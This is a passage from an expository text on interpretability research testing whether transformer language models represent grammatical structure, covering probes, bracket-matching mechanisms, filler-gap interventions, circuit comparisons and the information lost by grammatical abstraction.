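A different approach is to choose the weights by hand and prove that the resulting network follows the grammar. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this for grammars whose trees all have the same depth d and whose rules for any given symbol all have the same length. No symbol can contain another instance of itself, which excludes the grammar of keys and cabinets unless we limit the nesting.

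The construction assigns one layer to each level of the tree. Every possible tree shape (a tree without its labels) gets its own attention head in each layer. It also gets its own d coordinates in the activation vector, one per level. The shape determines where each phrase begins and ends, so the head can gather the parts of a phrase by position alone. The feed-forward step then looks up these parts in a memorised list of rules and writes the symbol for the whole phrase into the next coordinate. Each layer adds to the vector without erasing it, so the symbols from lower levels remain available.

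In one of the paper's examples, a sentence breaks off after seven words, when the network holds one finished large phrase, one finished smaller phrase and one leftover word. Another 5d + 7 feed-forward layers then work down the tree to determine which large phrase must come next, then which smaller one, and finally which two words are possible.

A grammar of depth 6 needs only six attention layers, even if its sentences have 729 words. In an earlier construction by Zhao and colleagues, the number of layers grew with sentence length. The newer construction needs a wide vector, though, with d numbers for every tree shape. Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar breaks the condition on rule lengths, since B can become two digits or three. A typical string of 247 digits also contains at least 82 of the lowest phrases. If each could have two digits or three, there would be at least 2⁸² shapes, or about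 5 × 10²⁴. The trained models had vectors of only 768 numbers, so they must have used a different method.

The theorem therefore establishes what a transformer can represent, but not what it will learn in training. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that small transformers tend to improve on many parts of a grammar at once instead of mastering them one by one. Training a model on one part first made its representations correspond better to the parts of the grammar, even when performance didn't improve. Two models can thus perform equally well but differ in how closely their internal states follow the grammar.

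### Many mechanisms for matching brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how large such differences can be. They used a language with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. After "[", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]". A conventional parser keeps unclosed brackets in a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items only at the end. This suggests that a transformer might attend to the most recent unclosed bracket, and earlier researchers had found attention patterns like this.

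But a transformer can also do the task while attending equally to everything. Suppose the first layer works out each bracket's type and depth, and the second adds up the results:

```
prefix                 [     (     )     (     )     total
square, depth 1       +1     0     0     0     0      +1
round,  depth 2        0    +1    −1    +1    −1       0
```

Each matched pair cancels out, leaving the unclosed square bracket. If several brackets are unclosed, the feed-forward step can pick out the deepest one. Wen and colleagues prove that, under minor further conditions, a two-layer transformer with a first layer of this kind can predict perfectly at every length only if matched pairs cancel. Otherwise each pair would leave a remainder, and enough remainders would drown out the deepest unclosed bracket. Many attention patterns meet this requirement, including uniform attention.

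Ordinary training also produced very different attention patterns. The researchers trained two-layer networks from 40 random starting points and compared their attention on the same string. The average difference between two networks (the sum of squared differences between their attention weights) was 2.20 with information about position and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for attention patterns chosen at random. All the trained networks were at least 97% accurate on strings of the length used in training. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore seems to depend on how freely the first layer can vary.

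Reading weights in isolation is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues prove that one can approximate any transformer by taking a sufficiently large random one and setting some of its weights to zero. Two transformers can therefore compute different functions and still have an identical weight matrix at a given place, so inspecting that matrix alone would not tell us which function the transformer computes.

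This is multiple realisation in a language whose rules we know completely. One property the realisations may share is that matched pairs cancel. The strings "[" and "[[]" allow the same continuations, so they belong to the same Myhill–Nerode class, and a network in which matched pairs cancel will treat them alike. Cancellation depends on the first layer's vectors and the second layer's weights together, so no single attention map reveals it. On strings about 16 times as long as those in training, the models did much worse, but those with better cancellation made fewer errors, and training a model to ignore matched pairs improved its accuracy. Wen and colleagues accept that studying a network's parts together can succeed where studying them one at a time fails.

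### When training leads to the hierarchical rule

A known grammar also lets researchers withhold the evidence that would decide between two rules, to see which one a network adopts. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" One can get this right by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb (the hierarchical rule) or just the first auxiliary (the linear rule). The test used sentences on which the rules disagree:

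```
statement:      My walrus who doesn't sing does move.
hierarchical:   Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?
linear:         Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?
```

A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on the first word, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. Transformers trained as language models, to predict every word of both the statement and the question, averaged about 76% over five training runs, with some runs reaching 100%. Ahuja and colleagues also tried four other training objectives, such as predicting only the question or only the auxiliary. The best average among these was 60%, even after they varied the size of the networks.

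They repeated the comparison with German questions, passives, changes from past to present tense, and simple agreement. Only language modelling gave high scores on all five tasks. Their explanation is that phrase structure helps predict every word of a sentence, whereas a network that only has to choose an auxiliary can manage with a simpler rule. In half the training examples, the network only had to copy a statement, and some of those statements had a relative clause on the subject. Without the copying examples, the language models' scores on English questions dropped sharply.

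A network can score well without learning the hierarchical rule. On the tense task, a network trained to predict only the output sentence did nearly as well as the language model. But in that data the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so a network can also get the right answer by making the verb agree with the first noun. A probe could identify the grammatical categories of words with 99% accuracy in the language model and only 50% in the other network.

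Both rules can also exist in one network. Ahuja and colleagues took a language model partway through training, when it scored 30% on the question task, and searched for attention heads they could switch off. Switching off one set of heads left a subnetwork that scored 100%. Switching off another left a linear subnetwork that scored 0% but still handled the training sentences perfectly. The same search failed on networks with random weights, so it had not simply created the rules. The researchers could usually find both subnetworks until the end of training, even as the full model moved towards the hierarchical rule. When they added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, they no longer found a linear subnetwork. Asking which rule the partly trained model realised would be misleading, since different parts of it could support either.

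To explain the preference for hierarchy, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars for the agreement task by simplicity and fit. Simpler grammars get a higher prior probability, and grammars that make the data more likely get a higher likelihood. Adding the logarithms gives a total, and the total closest to zero is best:

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
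|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free, verb agrees with subject | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Word by word, verb agrees with latest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the context-free grammar wins because it can reuse the same rules for phrases in different positions. Transformers trained on these sentences chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost 100% of the time. With 12 types, the crudest grammar wins, and transformers scored about 50%, showing no preference for either agreement rule. The match is suggestive but rests on only two datasets.

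The comparison also leaves out a word-by-word grammar that carries the subject's number along until the verb arrives, as the second grammar of keys and cabinets does. With only 180 sentence types in training and testing together, such a grammar could get every verb right without building a subject phrase. The scores are good evidence against agreement with the latest noun, but they don't establish that the transformers build trees. Ahuja and colleagues confine their explanation to Marr's computational level and make no claim about whether the networks contain the grammars.

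### From invented grammars to English

These experiments refute the general argument that a language model trained only on strings can represent only the statistics of strings. Allen-Zhu and Li's models were never trained on trees, yet a linear probe could recover most of the symbols in a string's tree. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) uses such results to argue that neural networks can in principle implement rich generative grammars. It adds that we have to find out case by case whether a network does so, and that the parses implicit in language models can be wrong.

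Allen-Zhu and Li made their invented languages more realistic by replacing the three digits with overlapping groups of words, 300 words in all, and the transformer's word vectors clustered by group. Errors in the text made a greater difference. Models trained on flawless strings correctly completed only about 30% of beginnings in which the researchers had corrupted some of the digits. Including corrupted strings in training raised this to 60–82%, depending on the kind of corruption. Since ordinary text is full of mistakes, the fragility of models trained on flawless strings may not extend to models trained on English.

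It is less clear whether a network trained on English would parse in the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li arranged their symbols in layers to make the networks easier to interpret, and they made the strings long and locally ambiguous so that parsing would require long-range planning. A grammar derived from parsed English sentences produces strings of only 28 words on average, with many local clues to their structure, and transformers with about 100,000 parameters can learn it. A model trained on English might therefore rely on those clues, whereas the models trained on digits needed something closer to dynamic programming.

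English also lacks an agreed list of rules. When a probe failed to find a symbol in the models of digits, the symbol was certainly in the tree. For English, the labels come from a linguist's analysis, so a probe may fail because the network lacks the structure or because the analysis is wrong.

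## Comparing the internal states of language models with linguistic analyses

To compare a model of English with a grammar, researchers have to supply a linguistic analysis and test how well it fits the model's internal states. Decoding the analysis from the activations is the easiest step. Showing that the model uses the decoded information is harder, and showing that a rival analysis would not fit equally well is harder still.

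### Trees as distances

Much of this work goes back to 2019, when John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe. It looks for a dependency tree, which links words directly to one another and has no separate nodes for phrases. In each link, one word is the head and the other depends on it. "The keys to the cabinet vanish" has this tree:

```
vanish
└─ keys
   ├─ The
   └─ cabinet
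      ├─ to
      └─ the
```

Counting links gives a distance between any two words. "Keys" is one link from "vanish" and "cabinet" is two, although "cabinet" comes right before the verb.

The probe is a table of numbers, B, that maps activation vectors into a new space. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for two words in the same layer, the probe's distance between them is the squared length of their difference after the mapping:

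```
d(i, j)  =  ‖ B (hᵢ − hⱼ) ‖²
```

Training adjusts B so that these distances match the tree distances as closely as possible across thousands of sentences annotated by linguists. For a new sentence, one computes all the distances and then uses a standard algorithm, described in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021), to connect the words into the tree with the smallest total distance.

The distances are squared because ordinary distances cannot fit most trees. In the example, "keys" has three neighbours ("The", "cabinet" and "vanish"), each of which is one link from "keys" and two links from the other two. If two points are each 1 away from a centre and 2 away from each other, they must lie on opposite sides of it, which leaves no place for a third. With squared distances, we can give every link its own direction, at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared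 distance between two words k links apart is then k, whatever the shape of the tree.

Hewitt and Manning found that the probe worked best in the middle layers of the models of the time. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that in 2020 other researchers recovered tree distances in many languages from a multilingual version of BERT, using the same B for every language.

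Distances show which words are linked, but not how. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same links. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, therefore trained a polar probe, which also uses direction. Here is a simplified version with two dimensions:

```
                              cat       chases    mouse
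The cat chases the mouse     (1, 0)     (0, 0)    (0, 1)
The mouse chases the cat     (0, 1)     (0, 0)    (1, 0)
```

In both sentences, each noun is at a squared distance of 1 from the verb and 2 from the other noun. But the subject always lies in the direction (1, 0) from the verb, and the object in the direction (0, 1). Training pushes the vectors for relations of the same type to be parallel and those for different types to be at right angles. Subtracting in the opposite order flips the vector's sign, so the sign shows which word is the head.

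In Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the polar probe aligned two relations of the same type more closely than two of different types about 95% of the time. The figure was 74% for the structural probe, 80% for the raw activations and 50%, which is chance, for a polar probe trained on a network with random weights. The raw activations probably do fairly well because nouns cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs. The polar probe recovered 63% of links with the right type and direction in Llama-2, and 70% in BERT-large.

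About 128 dimensions gave the best results, which Diego-Simón and colleagues contrast with predictions that encoding trees would take an unreasonably large space. The comparison is not quite fair to tensor products, because the 6,350 numbers calculated earlier store a whole tree in one vector, whereas the polar code spreads a tree over the vectors of all its words.

### The probe and the attractor

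These scores are averages over ordinary text, so they have the same weakness as average accuracy on agreement. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so a probe can do well by favouring words that are close together. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested both probes on 80,000 sentences built from templates. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting just three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

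Sentences like the running example were harder still for the polar probe. When one prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe produced more wrong trees than right ones. It tended to link the verb to both nouns, and as a result often lost the link between the preposition and its noun. These errors were more frequent when the nouns were both singular or both plural. Human readers, by contrast, are misled by nouns that differ in number from the subject.

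If a probe produces the wrong tree, the model may lack the right one, the probe may have learned in training to rely on how close words are to each other, or the model may encode trees in a way that no linear map can read. The model's choice of verb gives some guidance. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B, a similar but newer model, almost always chose the right verb after phrases such as "The parents near the cars". If a model did this while a probe linked the verb to "cars", either the model would have structure that the probe missed or it would be choosing its verbs without that structure.

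More reassuringly, the 2025 results also show that the predictability of the words made little difference to accuracy, as one would hope of a measure of syntax. But Diego-Simón and colleagues also cite *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) as evidence that probes do not generalise to sentences made of invented words. These findings are compatible because an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech that a probe can use, while an invented word has only its place in the sentence.

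### Why a readable tree may be an unused one

A syntactic probe learns from correct trees, so some of its success may be its own work. Maudslay and Cotterell remark that it differs from an ordinary parser mainly in what the researcher wants it for. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. In a control task, the researcher replaces the linguistic labels with random ones. For parts of speech, "keys" might always count as a preposition and "cabinet" as a verb. Since nothing in the model's training could have prepared it for these labels, a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

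```
selectivity  =  accuracy on the linguistic task  −  accuracy on the control task
```

A probe can have low selectivity even if it learns little by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. It scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random labels, so its selectivity looked low, although other tests had suggested that it learned very little by itself. This is probably because the random label depends only on the word, and the activations already record which word is at each position, so they supply most of what the control task requires.

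The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as evidence that a representation genuinely encodes a property, but the model may not use that property. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) distinguishes between properties that occur in a representation and those the model uses. In the earlier example with u and v, a probe on v could be highly selective although v has no effect on the verb. Selectivity concerns what the probe contributes, so we have to change the activations to learn whether the model uses the property.

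### Plural in twenty-three languages

Brinkmann and colleagues combined probes with changes of this kind to find out whether models use the same states for number, gender and tense in different languages. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers designed for 23 languages. To divide the activations into parts, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

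```
x  =  b  +  f₁v₁  +  f₂v₂  +  ...  +  error
```

Here b is a fixed vector, each v is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. On any given text, most features have a strength of zero.

For every combination of language and grammatical property, the researchers trained a probe on the middle layer and estimated which 32 features affected the probe most. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have it. When they removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

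This experiment shows that the probes depend on shared features, but gives little evidence about whether the model itself uses them. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama-3 translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to an artificial strength. They then checked whether the translation had changed, for example from singular to plural. Setting one feature was often enough to change the intended grammatical property, and others rarely changed with it, but for some properties the method often failed. The strengths also had to be tuned for each language and were typically beyond anything that occurs in normal text, which sometimes made the output nonsensical.

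Some features that strongly affected a probe had much less effect on what the model wrote, so the risk with probes also arises in this large model. The successful translations are still good evidence that parts of the state "plural" are not specific to one language. But they do not show that the state is used in the same rules in every language, and languages use such categories differently. For example, the same noun can have different genders in related languages.

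### Fillers and gaps

Linguists use grammars to make stronger claims than that there is a state for "plural". They may claim, for example, that sentences which look quite different follow the same rule. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is understood as the object of "liked", although it isn't in the object's usual place. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty place a gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions contain fillers and gaps, and many theories derive them all by one mechanism.

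Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models also share a mechanism. They built pairs of sentence beginnings that were nearly the same except that one had a filler. The expected next word or punctuation mark is in brackets:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
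| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked [.] | I wonder if the man liked [him] |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like [?] | Did the man like [him] |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked [was] | The boy and the man liked [him] |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] |
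| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked [was] | That the man liked [it] |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked [.] | Actually, the man liked [the boy] |

Each construction also had versions with inanimate fillers ("what the man built") and versions with a second clause ("who the nurse said that the man liked"). The three models were from the Pythia family and had 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

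The method, distributed alignment search, learned a single direction separately at each word position and layer. Replacing the value along this direction with the value from the sentence with a filler should make the model continue "I know that the man liked" with a full stop instead of "him". If the same direction also works in a cleft, the model represents the two constructions partly in the same way.

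To measure the effect, the researchers compared the probabilities before and after the swap:

```
ODDS  =  log [ P(him) / P(.) ] before   +   log [ P(.) / P(him) ] after
```

If "him" is nine times as likely as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop is nine times as likely as "him" afterwards, the score is ln 9 + ln 9 ≈ 4.4. A swap that doesn't change the relative likelihood of the two scores 0. For each word position, they reported the score of the best layer.

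The first of two control tasks was subject–verb agreement across a clause, as in "The boys that the man liked [are]", which links distant words but involves a different rule. The second contrasted verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, as in "that boy liked [him]" and "some man ran [.]". This second task has the same expected continuations as several of the filler–gap pairs, so a direction that only made full stops more likely should work on it too.

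In the main experiment, Boguraev and colleagues learned the direction from all the constructions except one and tested it on the remaining one. In single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger than in either control at every position. This is hard to explain if each construction has an entirely separate mechanism, or if the direction affects only the choice of punctuation.

But the effect also depended on whether the fillers in training and testing matched in animacy. At the verb, in the smallest model, the average score was about 9, and it was about 4.3 points higher when animacy matched than when it didn't. Including the tested construction in training made no significant difference. The usual grammars of English fillers and gaps do not refer to animacy. Part of the animacy effect may come from the words themselves, since animate and inanimate versions differ in the filler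 ("who" or "what") and in the alternative continuation ("him" or "it"). Either way, the learned direction encodes more than the presence of a filler.

The researchers then learned a direction from one construction at a time and tested it on each of the others, to find out which were good sources and which were good recipients. Frequent constructions tended to be sources and rare ones recipients. In a collection of 16,622 English sentences, the researchers counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 main-clause questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalisations. They suggest that the training data contains enough examples of frequent constructions for a model to develop robust mechanisms, which it then uses for rare constructions that resemble them.

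Two constructions do not fit the pattern. Relative clauses are the most frequent but were poor sources, and topicalisation is among the rarest but was a poor recipient. Boguraev and colleagues explain both exceptions by how much these constructions differ from the others. Only relative clauses attach to a noun, and only topicalisation has as its filler an ordinary phrase, such as "the boy", in front of the clause with nothing to link them. The measurements support a role for similarity, but the account of frequency is only a plausible hypothesis, because there are so few constructions and the two exceptions were explained afterwards.

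A third experiment applied directions learned from single-clause sentences to sentences with two clauses. If the model treats every clause alike, the directions should work in both clauses. In "who the nurse said that the man liked", they worked up to the first noun, before any word indicates that a second clause is coming. They were much weaker from "said" to the second "the", then recovered by the final verb. A grammar that passes the filler down through each clause by the same rule would suggest a steadier effect.

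### A shared mechanism, but whose?

The transfer between constructions supports the broad idea that they have something in common, but the effects of animacy and clause boundaries count against a single, fully general state. Boguraev and colleagues accept that the models may be noisily approximating a clean human rule, but point out that the rule could be just as fuzzy in people.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the experiment on a much smaller model, which had the design of GPT-2 Small and had learned from about 100 million words. This is roughly what an English-speaking child hears and reads by the age of 12. They compared main-clause questions with topicalisation:

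| Learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalisation | 7.8 | 9.8 |

Here too, a direction found in one construction also worked in another, but less well. Directions from the rarer construction transferred better, contrary to the frequency-based account, but this asymmetry disappeared with more training. This evidence for a specifically syntactic state is weaker than the larger study's because the comparisons lack an unrelated control task and, as Desai and Nair acknowledge, punctuation may have influenced the results.

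Desai and Nair also followed the model through training. The effects were close to zero after 1 million words and still weak after 10 million, an amount the designers of the training data associate with children aged 2 to 5. Children seem to be sensitive to fillers and gaps at about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that learners need biases specific to language. The result shows that this model learns more slowly than children. But children also learn from speech, sights and social interaction, as they note, and the experiment cannot separate those advantages from an inborn grammatical one.

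Even perfect transfer would not have favoured one theory of fillers and gaps over another. In Chomsky's account from the 1970s, the filler starts in the position of the gap and moves to the front. In Gerald Gazdar's phrase structure grammar of the early 1980s, nothing moves, and the labels in the tree record that a noun phrase is missing. Desai and Nair cite both among the theories that give these constructions a common mechanism. The swaps test for one variable, whether a filler is present, which both theories require. Choosing between them would require a state that only one theory posits, and a swap whose result depends on that state.

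### Do the parts of grammar belong together?

Another way to look for a grammar in a model is to test whether it is separate from the model's other abilities. Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a language network that responds to words and sentences but not to arithmetic or general reasoning. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues make a related distinction between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story).

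Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a division between formal and functional mechanisms in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using ten tasks. The five formal tasks covered subject–verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, plurals of invented words, and recognising that a rose is a type of flower. The functional tasks included naming capitals and keeping track of which object is in which box.

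For each task, researchers searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that is enough to do the task. To test a circuit for agreement, they ran the model on "The keys to the cabinet" but gave every connection outside the circuit the activity it had on "The key to the cabinet". The circuit had to preserve at least 85% of the model's original preference for a plural verb. On average, the circuit for agreement used 0.71% of a model's connections.

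They compared circuits by the share of connections that two circuits had in common and by how well the circuit for one task performed another, where 1 is as well as the whole model. These are the medians:

| Pair of tasks | Connections in common | Performance on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

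Comparing the circuits by location shows hardly any division between the formal tasks and the others, and the formal tasks do not form a network of their own. Much of the overlap comes from feed-forward steps that every task uses. Comparing the circuits by performance shows a modest division, which became clearer when Hanna and colleagues built them from whole components or single neurons. They argue that performance is a fair measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the most important connections.

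The low overlap between formal tasks is weak evidence against the view that models realise a grammar. No grammar implies that making a verb agree and knowing that roses are flowers use the same rule, and even within syntax many rules are separate. Most linguists would predict the weak transfer between fillers and agreement in the Pythia models. A test of grammar needs some tasks that a specific analysis treats alike and others that it treats differently, and the filler–gap study is more informative in this respect.

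### Head noun or nearest noun

Agreement is a simple case for working out such a test. Suppose we have found a place in a model, at the last word before the verb, that seems to hold the number the verb agrees with. It could hold the number of the head noun, the nearest noun, or the first noun, which is also the head in all the phrases used so far. The place could also have no effect on the verb.

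If the model normally gets the base phrase right, the hypotheses predict these verbs after an interchange intervention at this place:

| Base | Source | No effect | Head noun | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the keys to the cabinet | the key to the cabinet | are | is | is | is |
| the keys to the cabinet | the key to the cabinets | are | is | are | is |
| the key to the cabinet | the key to the cabinets | is | is | are | is |
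| the key to the cabinet | the cabinet's keys | is | are | are | is |

The swap in the top row, the obvious one to try, shows only that the place has some effect. The second swap separates the head-noun hypothesis from the nearest-noun hypothesis, but the nearest-noun hypothesis predicts the same verb as no effect. The third swap separates those two, because only a place that holds the nearest noun's number would change "is" to "are". In the last source phrase, the head is not the first noun, so the swap separates the head-noun hypothesis from the first-noun hypothesis. The second and fourth rows together distinguish all four hypotheses, because each one predicts a different pair of verbs.

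In the agreement task that Hanna and colleagues used, "keys" changes to "key" while "cabinet" stays the same. A part of the model that carried only the number of "cabinet" would be in the same state for both phrases, so the method would miss it. The small circuit they found is therefore good evidence that the number of "keys" reaches the verb, but it doesn't show whether the number of "cabinet" also has some influence. Testing that would require changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" and leaving "keys" alone. A model might follow the head noun and still be affected by the number of the nearest noun, as human readers are in some sentences.

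### Letting linguists restrict the search

In this example, we wrote down a few hypotheses before looking at the model. Salhan and Voudouris (2025), in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want to make this a general policy. They are concerned that, as discussed earlier, almost any algorithm fits almost any network when mappings are unrestricted, so they propose using linguistic theory to limit which alignments researchers may try. An alignment would have to connect activations with the variables of an established rule, and the rule would have to predict what happens when someone switches the relevant part of the model on or off.

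One of Salhan and Voudouris's examples is nasal assimilation in Turkish, a rule by which "n" is pronounced "ng" before "g", as in English "finger". So "sen" plus "ge" becomes "sengge" (in a rough spelling). The "n" doesn't change before "d", so "sen" plus "de" is "sende". If a model has a state that realises the rule, switching it off should produce a plain "n" before "g". Switching it on where it doesn't belong should produce "sengde", a form that Turkish speakers do not use. Salhan and Voudouris do not report a test of these predictions. They are useful because a model that had merely memorised common word forms would not be expected to produce "sengde".

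The policy would exclude many lookup tables and make different studies easier to compare. Its main risk is that researchers will find only the structure their theory already assumes. For example, the second small grammar has no subject phrase. If every permitted alignment has a variable for that phrase, a network organised like this grammar may still get a respectable score, and nobody will have tried the better description. Researchers made a similar mistake with Othello when they looked for black and white pieces.

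*Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the worry further by arguing that we must choose the variables before any causal analysis, and that the analysis cannot validate the choice. This seems right when we have only a single score for a single set of variables. But whoever chose the variables, we can test them on new sentences and reject them if they lead to false predictions. We can also compare two sets by how well they predict the same results.

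A theory is therefore safer as a source of hypotheses than as a filter. Researchers could give rival analyses equally flexible mappings. They could also test a rule no linguist believes, such as agreement with the second noun, in the same way to see how high a wrong hypothesis can score. Another option is to vary something the theory treats as irrelevant. Boguraev and colleagues varied animacy for this reason and learned something the standard analyses had not predicted.

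### Constituents or dependencies

The tree at the start of this section has no node for the phrase "the keys to the cabinet", but the first small grammar gives it one. Linguists call such a unit a constituent, and they have long disagreed about whether grammars should be built on constituents or on dependencies. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that probes could help decide such questions, because researchers can train the same type of probe on each theory's trees and compare the fit.

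Researchers have tried this with two versions of dependency grammar. Universal Dependencies, the scheme behind the tree above, generally makes content words the heads, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies gives that place to many function words, such as prepositions:

```
Universal Dependencies:      keys → cabinet → to
Surface-Syntactic version:   keys → to → cabinet
```

*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* reports a 2020 study in which structural probes on BERT and an older model, ELMo, fitted the first scheme better in most languages. The preference for nearby words probably does not explain this, at least in this phrase, since "keys" is right next to "to" and three words away from "cabinet". But "keys" and "cabinet" are related in meaning, and activations reflect meaning as well as syntax. The result might therefore show that the models' syntax is organised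 around content words, or only that the vectors of content words are closer together for other reasons. The two schemes also contain much the same information, so a researcher could recover much of one from a model that used the other.

Comparing constituents with dependencies is harder for a similar reason. If we mark the head of every phrase in a constituent tree, we can derive a dependency tree by linking the heads. We can also recover phrases from a dependency tree. For example, "keys" and everything that depends on it form the phrase "the keys to the cabinet". A probe that finds this group of words has found something both theories predict.

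In "The keys open the cabinet", a constituent analysis treats the verb phrase "open the cabinet" as a unit. A dependency analysis does not, because both nouns depend on "open", so the verb together with its dependents is the whole sentence. English offers some support for the constituent analysis, since in "The keys open the cabinet, and the crowbar does too", the word "does" stands for "opens the cabinet".

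One could look for a place in a model that holds "open the cabinet" as a whole, and replace its contents with the corresponding contents from "The keys scratch the table". If the model then treated the crowbar as scratching the table, that would fit the constituent analysis. It would not refute the dependency analysis, because the place might hold a verb and its object side by side, and the swap would then have moved both. Stronger evidence for constituents would be a stage of processing at which the verb and object could be replaced together but not separately. Even this evidence would depend on the assumption, which is part of neither theory, that the model stores each unit of the analysis in one piece.

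None of the experiments described here distinguishes between constituency and dependency analyses. They do rule out some simpler alternatives, such as a different mechanism for every filler–gap construction. The competing theories already agree on most of the structure the experiments have found.

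## What is lost when detail is left out

A grammar leaves out nearly everything about the system that realises it. Philosophers of science, following Martin Jones (2005), usually say that a description abstracts when it leaves something out and idealises when it misrepresents something for convenience. A road map abstracts by omitting trees and idealises by drawing winding roads as straight lines, which may mislead someone driving over a mountain.

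The small grammar of keys and cabinets both leaves out detail and idealises. It omits how long a reader takes over "cabinet", and this omission cannot make it false. It also gives the subject's number only two values. If a network's activations can lie anywhere between clearly singular and clearly plural, and the verb depends on where they lie, then calling the state PLURAL is an idealisation. Smolensky's view that symbolic rules only approximate what a network does implies that grammars idealise networks.

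Leaving out a detail can easily turn into claiming that it has no effect. "The verb depends on the subject's number" allows for other influences, but "the verb depends only on the subject's number" rules them out, so a single attractor that changes the verb refutes it. Calling a grouped description closed also rules out any influence from the omitted details, so one counterexample can refute that claim too.

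### Counting the lost bits

We can measure the loss with information theory. Suppose a system has eight equally likely low-level states. Identifying one of them takes 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions. If we group the states into two classes of four, SINGULAR and PLURAL, identifying the class takes 1 bit, so the grouping discards 2 bits.

Those 2 bits are harmless for predicting the next class only if, once we know the present class, they tell us nothing more about it. Let H(A | B) be the average number of bits we still need to identify A when we know B. Then the loss that matters is

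```
H(next class | present class)  −  H(next class | present low-level state)
```

This quantity is called conditional mutual information. Here it is for three ways in which the system might change at the next step:

| What happens at the next step | Bits needed, given the class | Bits needed, given the low-level state | Loss that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class never changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
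| Every state has a 1/4 chance of changing class | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| One state in each class always changes class, the others never do | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

In the last two systems the class changes a quarter of the time, so someone who saw only the classes over a single step could not tell the systems apart. But one system is itself random, so no amount of detail would remove the uncertainty, while in the other the uncertainty comes from the grouping.

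Because the measure is an average, it can hide rare errors. If only one state in a hundred changed class, the loss would be 0.08 bits, even though the grouped description would be wrong every time that state occurred. The measure also depends on what we want to predict. Even when the 2 bits don't help predict the next class, they may determine how quickly or strongly the system responds.

### What grammars usually omit

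Speakers' preferences come in degrees, but the small grammar only separates the sentences it generates from those it doesn't. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, discuss the choice between "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". English grammar permits both, and which one people prefer depends on the length of the phrases, whether the recipient is animate and what the speakers have already mentioned. People tend to avoid the shorter pattern with verbs borrowed from Latin, such as "return".

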